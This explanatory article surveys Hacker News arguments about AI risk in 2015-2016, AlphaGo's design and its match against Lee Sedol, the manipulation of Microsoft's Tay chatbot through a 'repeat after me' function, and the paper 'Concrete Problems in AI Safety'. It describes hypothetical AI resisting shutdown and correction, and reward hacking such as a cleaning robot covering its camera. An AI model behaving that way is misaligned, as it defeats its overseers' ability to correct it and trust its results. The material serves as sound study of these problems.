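# Hacker News and the AI safety debate of 2016

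## Hacker News and the argument over AI risk before March 2016

Hacker News (HN) is a website where users share links, mostly about software, science and business, and argue about them in comments. The startup investment company Y Combinator runs the site, whose users are mainly programmers and people in technology companies. During 2016 they returned to the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) whenever a large AI story broke. Their positions had mostly formed on the site over the previous eighteen months, often in disputes about *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

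### The site and its threads

On Hacker News, a user submits a link or their own text under a title, and other users give it points by voting for it. An algorithm ranks the front page by votes, age and comment activity (Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues, 2025, *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions*), and everyone sees the same ranking. A submission and its comments form a thread. Users can reply to the submission or to each other, so replies nest, and one thread often splits into several disputes that have little to do with the link. Moderators may change a title after people have begun to comment, so early comments sometimes respond to a title that is no longer there.

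Hacker News does not collect its users' professions or ages, so nobody knows exactly who used it in 2016. Its owner, Y Combinator, had a stake in the AI debate through its then president, Sam Altman. He wrote about the danger of AI on his personal blog in February 2015, and that December he became co-chair, with Elon Musk, of the new research organisation OpenAI.

Hacker News threads are poor evidence of what programmers in general believed. Commenters are self-selected, and points measure interest in a link rather than agreement, since a user may vote for an article to see others criticize it. The record of 2015 is also skewed because much of it survives through two websites about books. HackerNews Readings collects comments that recommend a book, with their names and dates. HN Books' *Hacker News Comments on Superintelligence* includes the replies around such comments, but without names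 and mostly without dates. Both over-represent people who had read Bostrom. People who thought the subject silly and never mentioned the book are missing unless they replied to someone who did. The comments are good evidence of which arguments were circulating and how people responded to them.

No count of the 2016 HN threads on AI appears to exist, and one would be needed to learn which side had more support. A later study shows how much work such a count takes. To learn how HN received AI software projects, Meakpaiboonwattana and colleagues collected 2,195 submissions and 4,476 comments from May 2022 to May 2024. They kept only comments that answered a submission directly, since someone who writes "I agree" further down may not be talking about the project. They found no earlier labelled set of HN comments to build on, so two of them labelled 385 submissions and 385 comments by hand as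 positive, negative or neutral, first separately and then together. On comments their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then tested four language models against these labels. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, scored 0.76 out of 1 on comments, and the weakest scored 0.60. Neutral comments aside, the team found more praise than criticism. Views on AI risk would be harder to classify, because a person can admire a program and still fear where the field is going.

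### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a "dense meditation" according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), became an unlikely best-seller. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. The argument that such an intellect could be disastrous does not depend on its being evil.

The argument starts from a distinction between final and instrumental goals. A final goal is what the makers set a system to achieve, and instrumental goals are whatever helps it get there. Very different final goals call for much the same instrumental ones. More money, energy and computing power help with nearly any task, and a system can't finish its task if someone switches it off. So a capable system would tend to gather resources and resist interference, whatever its purpose. Bostrom adds that almost any level of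 intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, a system would not acquire decent values just by becoming more intelligent.

The usual illustration is the paperclip maximizer, a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. To make more of them, it consumes everything people need. In machine learning terms, the fault is in its objective function, the measure that training pushes a system to raise or lower, which here counts only paperclips. In January 2015 an HN user called enoch_r told the same story about a machine built to calculate the digits of pi. Altman made the point without an example in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, in a passage that another user, jeremynixon, later quoted on HN. Altman wrote that the more likely danger is a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and uses up what people live on while pursuing something else.

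In December 2015, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, published *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on Slate Star Codex opposing OpenAI's plan to publish its work. The essay considered whether a very intelligent machine would understand what its makers had meant. Alexander argued that it might understand perfectly well and carry on anyway, since knowing where a drive came from does not remove it. Google corrects its Maps program when it sends a driver towards a cliff, but a system more powerful than its makers might not accept the correction.

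How much time people would have to notice such a fault depends on how fast AI improves. Alexander thought a "hard takeoff" was possible, in which AI would go from the level of a cow to far above the human level in about a month. He cited evolution, which took millions of years to get from cow-like animals to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from there to nuclear weapons, apparently without any great redesign of the brain. This is suggestive, but it is a single case and concerns brains rather than programs. On 18 December 2015, a user called mindcrime, probably responding to the essay, asked whether a machine would really be comparable to a nuclear bomb, even if it could be smarter than people. The answer depends on how much more power greater intelligence gives, and mindcrime, who had not yet read Bostrom, declined to take a side.

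In January 2015 a commenter raised a more practical objection to the paperclip story, complaining that nobody in their right mind would build a machine with only one objective. The commenter argued that a machine that can understand an order for paperclips can also understand orders to leave the ecosystem alone, stop at 100 million, and rest on Sundays. The user jessriedel replied that the story was meant to show that a harmless-sounding goal puts no limit on the damage, not to predict what would happen. In jessriedel's view, the real danger is a design that fails for reasons its makers did not foresee. The two disagreed less than it seemed, since a cap on the number of paperclips does deal with the toy case. But "leave the ecosystem alone" works only if the machine takes the words as the speaker intended them, and Bostrom's side doubts that it would.

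### The mood outside the site

Newspaper readers were encountering the same fears. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) examined more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to May 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated each paragraph's relevance and optimism on five-point scales and marked any hopes or concerns it expressed from a list that included better healthcare and loss of control.

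Coverage of AI rose steeply from 2009. Throughout the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of it more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, and worry about jobs also grew sharply. Both findings can be true because an article can welcome medical uses of AI and still quote somebody who is afraid of it.

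The figure for loss of control is the less reliable of the two. It rests on 231 mentions in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of three workers had marked it. When they checked that rule on a different concern, military uses, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. They also trained a classifier on the newspaper paragraphs and ran it on posts from 2010 to 2015 on Reddit, a much larger discussion site. They found that fear of losing control rose there too, but they did not examine HN.

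### Near and far dangers in the comments of 2015

Much of the argument on HN was about which dangers deserved attention. Near-term risk is harm, such as accidents, surveillance or lost jobs, from AI systems that exist or will soon be used. Long-term risk is harm, including loss of human control, from future AI that matches or exceeds human ability in general.

On 15 January 2015, in a thread about Musk's worries and $10 million for AI safety research, the user ggreer scolded other commenters for dismissing long-term AI safety too easily. According to ggreer, they argued that superhuman AI is impossible, that anything smarter than people would also be more moral, and that it could be kept in a sealed-off computer. In March AndrewKemendo, who had clearly read the literature, called the subject "wild speculation" and objected that even the researchers trying to build superhuman AI had no path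 to it.

Chubot wrote the fullest sceptical comment in the collection on 19 April 2015. Chubot had read *Superintelligence* because Musk recommended it, and liked Bostrom's admission that the book was probably wrong in places, but thought its premise was flawed. Chubot expected special-purpose AI that takes in huge amounts of information and returns ingenious answers, a "plant-like" intelligence with no motive to take over anything. Chubot therefore saw no need to think about the superintelligence threat yet, but did see a need to think about companies that gather everybody's personal data and shape their behaviour, and could easily imagine Facebook or Google deciding to sway an election.

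Some researchers were saying similar things in public. Tim Oates (2015), in *Why We Shouldn’t Fear Artificial Intelligence*, complained that the press mixed doomsday theories with legitimate concerns about privacy. In another article that month, quoted on his university's website (UMBC, 2015), he suggested that a discontented AI would be more likely to slack off at work than to destroy humanity. On HN, jeremynixon answered that Oates had overlooked the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and so surpasses the limits of current systems. The joke about slacking off also does not address Bostrom's argument, in which the machine is not discontented.

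A longer exchange began with another article on how limited AI still was. HN Books gives no date for the opening comment, but the site seems to list comments from newest to oldest, which would put this one between 30 January and 16 July 2015. A mention of Altman's blog post rules out the first weeks of that span. The commenter accepted everything in the article and agreed that a program that had learned to play Atari video games was not about to take over the world, but worried that readers would count such articles as a win for the side that saw nothing to fear. The commenter argued that the economic effects of self-driving cars and the control of machines smarter than people were "two different problems to solve, on different timescales", and that both deserved the effort of capable people.

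The main opponent replied that nobody could say what hardware artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would need, or who would pay for it, and that one could not reason about such a machine, let alone regulate it. Someone else compared the effort to writing traffic rules for flying cars, and another user answered that people were already having exactly this discussion about drones. Another commenter cited email, whose designers had not considered that a sender could reach millions of strangers at almost no cost. By the time spam arrived, they could no longer fix the protocol. This is a fair warning about putting safety off, but email's designers had a protocol to examine. Nobody had a design for AGI in 2015, so the opponent's objection remained, and it was unclear what early safety work should focus on.

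Engineers in the thread offered a partial answer. One contrasted releasing software quickly and repairing it later with the stricter methods used for aircraft and missile silos, and wanted those methods for any advanced AI. The commenter wrote that an AI could do great damage without being superintelligent if it was "a bad machine that was put in an important job". Machine learning researchers use the word "accident" for a similar idea, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design of an AI system rather than from deliberate misuse. The term covers both the paperclip maximizer and a faulty program in a hospital.

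The two camps could also draw different conclusions from the same facts. In another exchange from the first half of 2015, a sceptic asked how a clever program would actually hurt anyone. Replies suggested that it could send a letter tricking a laboratory into mixing a deadly virus, attack through badly secured household devices, or fake a missile warning. The sceptic was already very concerned about laboratories, insecure devices and missile systems, and did not see what superintelligence added.

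### Could AI automate programming?

The tone had changed little by the end of January 2016. When the user mattmanser told another user that they had not done even cursory research into superintelligence, the other user replied that they were halfway through Bostrom's book and did not dismiss superintelligence, but thought it unlikely.

The next exchange in HN Books is also undated, but it appears above mattmanser's comment of 31 January in the list, and the commenter who began it wrote "pending AlphaGo victory". It therefore belongs to the weeks before AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, finished its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol in mid-March. The commenter suggested that programmers would take automation seriously once their own jobs were at stake, and later explained that this was partly a joke. The underlying argument was inductive. People had called chess, the quiz show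 *Jeopardy!* and Go essentially human until computers mastered them, and work that machines have taken over rarely goes back to people. The commenter saw no reason why programming, including the programming of AI, should be an exception. If it was not, Bostrom's intelligence explosion became a sensible idea, though not necessarily an imminent one.

One programmer answered that programmers would all love to write such a program, but that it was not coming soon. A better objection was that Go, however hard, has exact rules, while programming consists largely of making a vague wish precise enough for a computer. Another user doubted that this was programming. They said that finding out what people want and writing it down clearly is a separate skill, even if the same employee often has to do both. On that view, the objection covers only part of a programmer's job, and writing code could still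 be automated. The original author conceded that people are bad at predicting when such things will happen, and gave Go as an example, since experts had not expected a computer to win for another ten years or more.

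## AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, March 2016

Between 9 and 15 March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, in Seoul. Go is a board game more than 2,500 years old in which two players take turns placing black and white stones, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. HN users who had been arguing about AI in general terms now had a particular program to argue about, and much of their discussion was about how it worked.

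### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go has far too many possible sequences of moves for a program to work through every one to the end. In *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's own account of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote that the search space is more than a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) times larger than that of chess. Chess programs look some moves ahead and then score the position with a formula, for instance by counting pieces. Nobody had found a good formula for Go, where the worth of a stone depends on other stones all over the board.

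DeepMind cut the search down with two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of connections. The policy network gives each possible move in a position a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few promising ones. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search need not follow every line to the end of the game.

A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search combines them. It runs many simulated games from the current position, choosing moves for both players, and keeps a branching record of the results. At each step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest score, which in simplified form is

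Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations that included the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets the weight of the second part. The search favors an untried move if the policy network rates it highly. As N grows, the second part shrinks and Q counts for more. When a simulation reaches a position it has not recorded, AlphaGo estimates the winner, partly with the value network and partly by playing the game out quickly, and updates Q for every move along the way. After many simulations, it plays the move that has done best.

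DeepMind trained the policy network from scratch. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, the network had 13 layers and trained on 30 million positions from 160,000 games, each position paired with the move the player made. It learned to predict the human move 57% of the time, against a previous record of 44%. Imitation alone was unlikely to beat the best players, so DeepMind then had its networks play thousands of games against each other and adjusted them to favour whatever had led to wins, a method called reinforcement learning. The improved policy network could defeat leading Go programs without any search. DeepMind also used positions from that network's games, whose winners were known, to train the value network to judge positions.

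AlphaGo's training rewarded only winning. A win by half a point counted as much as a win by twenty, so the program would give up points if that made victory more certain. This repeatedly misled people watching.

### From Fan Hui to Lee Sedol

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against the best other programs. It also beat them after giving them four free moves at the start. From 5 to 9 October 2015 it played Fan Hui, the European champion, in private at DeepMind's London office and won 5–0. No program had beaten a professional in an even game before. But Fan was ranked 2-dan, near the bottom of the professional scale, while Lee was 9-dan, the top rank. Lee had said he was confident of winning.

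In the first game, on 9 March, the commentator on the official broadcast believed until near the end that Lee was ahead, but DeepMind's engineers could see the program's own estimate and expected to win. Lee resigned after about three and a half hours. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) noted that AlphaGo surprised the expert commentators with several creative moves in the second game. In the most famous, move 37, AlphaGo left a group of stones in one area and placed a stone below a single white one elsewhere. Metz's *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go* (2016) reported that Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply and that the commentators could not begin to evaluate the move.

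AlphaGo won that game and the third, Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo took a close fifth game on 15 March to win the match 4–1. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have won at least four of the five games about 19% of the time. The match established that AlphaGo played at a world-class level, but five games were too few to tell whether it was stronger than Lee, or by how much.

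### The first game on Hacker News

An HN thread about the video of the first game got 51 points. In the copy at *Hacker News Comments on Match 1*, users complain that the stream kept freezing and that the commentators knew nothing about AI. Before the game, pschanely wondered whether this was the most important contest between human and computer of their lifetimes, and thought it should be a bigger deal. It was a very big deal in East Asia, and Google reported that tens of millions of people in China watched the matches live. Another user noticed that halfway through the game the commentators had started calling AlphaGo "he". The same user had read that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played mechanically, and found AlphaGo's style much more human.

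The most substantial comments came from clickok, who knew about neural networks and reinforcement learning but did not play Go. This background helped little. Clickok could follow the tactics but not the grand strategy, and found it odd to watch something complicated happen without being able to appreciate it. Clickok wrote that a programmer could write a strong tree-search program for chess in a weekend and get some feeling for how it "thinks", and could even imagine doing a primitive version of Deep Blue's search by hand. But working out a few of the judgements of AlphaGo's value network with pen and paper would probably take longer than the match allowed.

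The amount of arithmetic is the weaker part of this comparison, since nobody could have redone Deep Blue's whole search by hand either. The stronger part is that Deep Blue's evaluation had named components, so its programmers could check how much of a score came from material and how much from king safety. AlphaGo's value network turns a board into a single number through millions of unlabelled connections, so DeepMind could not have learned why a position looked good even from a complete record of the calculation.

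Clickok made other points, which a blogger copied the same day into a post called *Toughts on alphago beating Lee Sedol*. The program had apparently improved a great deal since October, and clickok found it "kinda shocking" that a middling professional player could become one of the best in the world so quickly. Clickok's explanation was that progress is fairly rapid once somebody finds an approach that works, though finding this one had taken longer. Clickok remembered a 2009 thesis that mentioned David Silver's early experiments with learning algorithms for Go, seven years before Silver's team beat Lee. Clickok also expected more frequent results like this one, because more people were entering the field, algorithms were getting better, and makers of graphics chips now saw deep learning research as a market.

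The blogger agreed about the speed and put the gain at 500 to 600 Elo rating points, enough that the March version would be expected to score about 95 to 97% against its predecessor. Borrowing an image from Bostrom, the blogger concluded that the AI train was moving fast and that "once at Humanville station, it will swoosh right by".

The user nopinsight also drew on Bostrom that day. Replying to someone who had apparently stressed the benefits of superintelligence, nopinsight agreed that these could be enormous but wrote that the risks were existential, threatening humanity's survival. nopinsight called for much more research on trustworthy AI and asked people to consider contributing to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit where Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, worked. HackerNews Readings preserves the comment but not its thread,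 so it is unclear whether the match prompted it. The argument comes from Bostrom's book and does not depend on Go. If anything, AlphaGo made the case for MIRI harder to judge, because the institute preferred designs that people could analyse mathematically, and AlphaGo relied on networks that nobody could interpret.

### From Go to general intelligence

In the exchange at HN Books, the commenter who had asked before the match why programming should escape automation also argued that DeepMind had won at both Go and Atari video games with the same approach. To the commenter, this suggested that human engineers could develop important general-purpose algorithms. Silver and Hassabis similarly stressed that AlphaGo did not run on hand-written rules about good play, and they hoped to extend its methods to climate modelling and the analysis of disease.

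Saying that AlphaGo and DeepMind's Atari player used "the same approach" was too strong. DeepMind used neural networks and reinforcement learning in both, but the Atari player worked from the pixels on the screen, without human games to copy or a tree search. DeepMind also trained a new network for each Atari game, so skill at one did not carry over to the next. The two projects shared a way of building specialized systems, which is valuable but some distance from building one system that can do many things.

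AlphaGo's training supports the sceptic's reply on HN that Go is an unusually well-defined task. Because the rules are exact, a computer can play as many games against itself as its owners can pay for, and every game ends with an undisputed winner. A program learning to negotiate a contract has no perfect simulator to practise in and no agreed score. The rapid progress in Go was therefore good evidence about other tasks with a perfect simulator and an agreed score, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

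The same commenter had anticipated the objection that a machine might be able to do a programmer's job, but only with a server farm that cost more than a human. The commenter doubted that this would last, since calculators do arithmetic far faster and better than people. The objection had some force in 2016, because the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips.

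A researcher tried to calm the press in a post on the website of the computing magazine CACM. The researcher called mastering Go "a great accomplishment" but "quite far from everything", and warned that exaggerated reports would end in disappointment. Exploration was one of several unsolved problems the post listed. A program that mostly repeats what has worked, with small random changes, may never find a reward that takes a long series of unfamiliar steps to reach. DeepMind's Atari player did badly at games with such rewards.

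AlphaGo's improvement between October 2015 and March 2016 is evidence that human ability is not a natural stopping place for AI. In five months it went from the level of a low-ranking professional to that of a champion, a distance that a Go player may spend a lifetime failing to cover. This was not an example of the intelligence explosion that Bostrom describes, because although AlphaGo got better by playing itself, DeepMind's engineers designed the learning method and kept working on it between the matches.

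### Game 4 and move 78

Lee had already lost the match by Sunday 13 March. AlphaGo was ahead again in the fourth game when Lee, at move 78, wedged a stone between two of the program's stones near the middle of the board. The Chinese professional Gu Li called it "God's move", and Google later described it as a 1-in-10,000 move. If the policy network gave the move a P of about 0.0001, the search formula may explain what went wrong. The second part of the move's score would have been 3,000 times smaller than for an equally untried move with P at 0.3, so the search would have spent very little time on what followed.

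AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake. Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the program had thought it was doing well and did not realise its error until around move 87. He explained that by "thought" he meant the value network's output, an estimated chance of winning that was about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply eight moves later.

After that AlphaGo played several moves that even weak players could see were bad. Experience with other programs that use the same kind of search suggests the most likely explanation. In a losing position, nearly every sensible move loses in simulation, so the best results can come from a move that works only if the opponent misses an obvious answer. A strong human in trouble would limit the damage and wait for a real chance. AlphaGo had no model of Lee as a player who would never miss the obvious answer. Lee kept answering correctly,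 and AlphaGo's position got worse, even though he was very short of time. American Go E-Journal (2016) reported that he played for nearly two hours on his last period of overtime. AlphaGo eventually resigned.

At the press conference, a journalist pointed out that experts had hesitated to call AlphaGo's strange moves mistakes because its earlier odd moves had turned out well. The journalist asked what would happen if a medical system recommended something that looked wrong and doctors assumed it was right. Hassabis replied that AlphaGo was a prototype and that healthcare software would need stringent testing.

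That answer is reasonable up to a point, but AlphaGo had already been tested extensively. Winning 499 of 500 games shows that a program rarely fails against opponents like those in the test. It is weaker evidence of how the program will do against someone looking for a position where it fails. Lee had been steering towards complicated positions since the third game, at first without success. The value network's confidence did not protect against the mistake, because the same training had produced both.

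AlphaGo played its worst moves because it misjudged an unfamiliar position. Its objective was still to win, as DeepMind intended, whereas Bostrom worried about programs with the wrong objective. Stronger Go programs still had this kind of weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the best programs of the time, with a tactic that researchers had found by training another program to attack it.

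### Ten years later

During the match Hassabis said that DeepMind thought it could train the program without any human games. It did so in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from playing itself and soon surpassed the version that had beaten Lee. A successor, AlphaZero, used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. This showed that the approach worked for other board games, though all three have exact rules and a clear winner.

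*From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes AlphaGo as the start of the modern era in AI and move 37 as a sign that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. AlphaGo's connection to later systems is less direct than this suggests. AlphaFold, DeepMind's best-known work in biology, predicts the shapes of proteins and does not use AlphaGo's tree search. The general-purpose systems of 2026 grew out of language models, which got their breadth from enormous amounts of human writing. But developers then trained those models further with reinforcement learning, above all in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. The HN sceptic was right that a well-defined task makes learning much easier, but wrong to exclude programming from such tasks, since passing or failing tests gives a learning system feedback similar to the result of a game.

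## Microsoft's Tay and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", March to June 2016

On 23 March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay that wrote in the style of a teenage girl. The company withdrew it within about a day because it was posting racist abuse. In June, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper about unintended harm from machine learning systems. HN users had spent much of 2015 arguing over whether to worry about existing systems or about superintelligence. Tay was an existing system that failed in public, and the paper proposed research meant to help with both kinds of danger.

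### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, who could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The company already ran a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, for some 40 million users in China, and wanted to know whether a chatbot like it would be as captivating in a very different culture. Tay sent over 96,000 tweets, about 100 a minute, in the 16 hours between its first message and its last, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019).

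At 11 a.m. on the day Tay launched, a thread about it opened on /pol/, a 4chan board whose anonymous users enjoy provoking people they consider conventional. They egged each other on to get offensive answers out of Tay, mostly by trial and error, and showed no sign of knowing how it worked. Some Twitter users found that Tay would post whatever they wrote after "repeat after me". Walker (2016) described this function in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* the day after the launch, when Microsoft had already halted the project.

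The function accounts for some of the worst tweets, but not all. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. When another asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Neither user had asked it to repeat anything. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* also described Tay as first parroting people and later generating such remarks itself.

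It is unclear where those remarks came from. According to MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), Microsoft had built Tay from public data and material written by its staff, and designed it to work users' text into its replies. A remark about Hitler could have come from that day's users or from the older data. Microsoft published neither the model nor a log of what it had learned, and it deleted the offensive tweets. Ingram's *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016) notes that screenshots survive, but a screenshot of a single tweet may leave out the request that produced it. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether its programmers wrote the "repeat after me" function or Tay learned it from conversations. The popular story that Twitter users taught an innocent program to be a Nazi in one day may be partly true, but the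 evidence doesn't establish it.

According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing on 30 March, and it was soon posting the same message over and over until the company took it down again.

### Users, filters or data

In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised and wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" for this one. He did not say what the vulnerability was. The "repeat after me" function is the obvious candidate, though it would not explain the answer about the Holocaust. "Coordinated" also overstates what happened on /pol/, where people were mostly trying things and posting the results.

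Other people thought Microsoft should have expected this. Ingram's article pointed to the lack of basic precautions, such as a blacklist of words or human moderators. Microsoft had given Tay safe stock answers on a few sensitive subjects, among them Eric Garner, whom a New York police officer had killed in 2014, so its staff had thought about dangerous topics but left out Hitler. According to New America, Caroline Sinders, a designer who had worked on chatbots, held the makers responsible, arguing that a bot that strangers can teach to be racist has a design flaw.

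A third group focused on the material that such programs learn from, rather than on Microsoft or the trolls. An article at Zeus News asked how anyone could train AI on public data without including "the worst traits of humanity". O'Reilly's *Learning from Tay* compared Tay with Google Photos, which in 2015 had labelled a black couple as gorillas, and argued that what people fear in AI is their own worst selves.

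These explanations are partly compatible. Hostile users were the immediate cause of much of the abuse, but any company that puts a chatbot on Twitter will encounter them, so they don't excuse the lack of a defence. Lee wrote that Microsoft had done extensive user studies and had stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience", but tests with cooperative users reveal little about how a program will respond to people trying to break it. The flawed-data explanation is the hardest to assess, because it would apply fully only if Tay's offensive answers came from its training data, which nobody outside Microsoft could check.

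Commenters on Slashdot's *Microsoft's 'Teen Girl' AI Experiment Becomes a 'Neo-Nazi Sex Robot'* divided along similar lines. One suspected 4chan, and another wrote "I blame the parent" and said they meant it quite seriously. Slashdot is a separate, older technology site, so its comments are not evidence of what HN users thought.

### The five problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may give the system the wrong objective function, or may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. Or the objective may be right, but the system does harm because it has learned too little or from the wrong examples. Within this scheme, the paper described five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

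The first problem is negative side effects. If a robot earns points only for moving a box across the room, and a vase stands in the way, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but nobody can list everything a robot might damage. An HN commenter had answered the paperclip story by proposing a general order to leave the ecosystem alone. Amodei and colleagues tried to express such an order mathematically, which proved difficult. Penalizing the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start would make it try to stop people from changing anything. Comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing works better, but doing nothing is not safe for a robot that is holding a heavy box. They also considered penalizing the robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. However, a standard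 measure of influence counts the distinct outcomes an agent can choose between, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes scores only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not.

The second problem is reward hacking, in which the robot scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. If it earns points for seeing no mess, it can disable its vision. If it earns points for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If it earns points for using bleach, because the designer noticed that a robot that cleans well uses a lot of it, it can pour bleach down the drain.

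A calculation that is not in the paper shows why a robot would do this. Suppose the robot has 100 steps and earns 1 point for each step in which it sees no mess. Cleaning the office takes 20 steps, during which the mess is still visible, so the robot earns 80 points. Covering the camera takes 1 step, so it earns 99.

| What the robot does | Steps used | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the office | 20 | 80 |
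| Covers its camera | 1 | 99 |

The robot can learn to cover its camera without any wish to deceive, because a learning method that favours the highest-scoring behaviour will favour covering the camera once the robot has tried it. A longer working day would not help, since the gap would stay at 19 points. A limit of 80 points per day would only produce a tie. A fine of more than 19 points for covering the camera would work until the robot discovered that it could earn 95 points by pushing the mess under a rug in 5 steps. A robot that was worse at learning might never find either trick and would go on cleaning, so improving a robot's ability to learn can make its behaviour worse.

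The third problem, scalable oversight, arises because good checks take a lot of time. The best measure of the robot's work might be how happy the owner would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Relying on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, makes reward hacking possible again. Amodei and colleagues suggested training the robot on a few careful evaluations and having it learn which quick checks predict their results. They also proposed a simple experiment: give a program its reward in only a random 10% of its practice runs and see whether it learns nearly as fast as it would with a reward in every run.

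In the camera example, occasional checks could be enough. Suppose the owner inspects a random fraction p of the robot's days and gives it no points if the camera is covered. Covering the camera then earns 99 × (1 − p) on average, which falls below 80 when p is more than 19/99, so the owner would need to check about one day in five. This assumes the robot cannot predict the inspections and the owner cannot be fooled.

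Safe exploration, the fourth problem, concerns harm done while learning. A robot has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what works, and one of them might be putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. AlphaGo could lose any number of practice games without harm, but a robot helicopter that experiments near the ground might be destroyed by its first crash. Engineers can program the helicopter to climb whenever it gets too low, which works well if they know in advance everything that can go wrong. For a system that runs a power grid, they probably do not. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" recommended practising in simulators and limiting experiments to situations that the system can recover from, and compared this to learning about tigers by buying a book instead of a tiger.

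The last problem is distributional shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it works in. A robot trained on factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office dog with soap. Worse, it may do so with full confidence. AlphaGo's errors in the fourth game were somewhat similar.

Statisticians have a partial remedy. If p₀(x) is how common a situation x was in training and p*(x) is how common it is in use, the designer can give each training example the weight p*(x)/p₀(x), provided the right response to each situation is the same in both places. If carpeted rooms made up 1% of the training examples but make up half of the offices, each carpeted example counts 50 times. This lets the designer estimate how well the robot will do before it starts work. Amodei and colleagues thought the method too fragile for safety. Without labelled examples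 from the new place, the designer cannot test whether the right responses stay the same, and the weights become enormous for situations that rarely appeared in training.

### Which of the problems did Tay have?

The paper does not analyse Tay, but one of its examples of distributional shift is similar to what happened, a language model that produces offensive text while confidently treating it as harmless. Of the paper's five problems, distributional shift fits Tay best. Microsoft had tuned Tay on cooperative testers and been reassured by XiaoIce's millions of users, then released it to people who behaved quite differently.

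The match is imperfect because Tay's users were looking for its weak points, whereas nobody arranged the robot's office to confuse it. Amodei and colleagues put deliberate attacks under a separate heading, security, and distinguished them from abuse, in which an attacker uses an AI system to harm others. By their definitions, tricking Tay was a breach of security, and using it to insult particular people was closer to abuse. If Microsoft's programmers wrote the "repeat after me" function, its misuse can be explained without machine learning, because the function worked as designed but for users they had not considered.

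Scalable oversight fits loosely, since no team of moderators could have read 100 tweets a minute before they went out. Safe exploration also fits if Tay was learning from its conversations, because it was then learning in public, where a mistake reached thousands of people. Lee defended the practice by saying that AI developers need to "iterate with many people and often in public forums". Side effects and reward hacking have little to do with the case. Nothing Microsoft published suggests that Tay was trying to maximize a score, so it does not illustrate the failure that most resembles Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. Tay was a bad machine in an unimportant job, to adapt a phrase an HN engineer used in 2015.

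### Starting from existing systems

The paper avoided the HN sceptics' objection that nobody had a design for AGI to examine. Amodei and colleagues wrote that accidents can be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it tends to produce imprecise speculation. They proposed studying faults in current machine learning that they expected to matter more as systems became more capable, acted in more complicated surroundings and worked with less supervision. Olah (2016) gave the same reason in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, writing that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and that it was time to develop practical methods.

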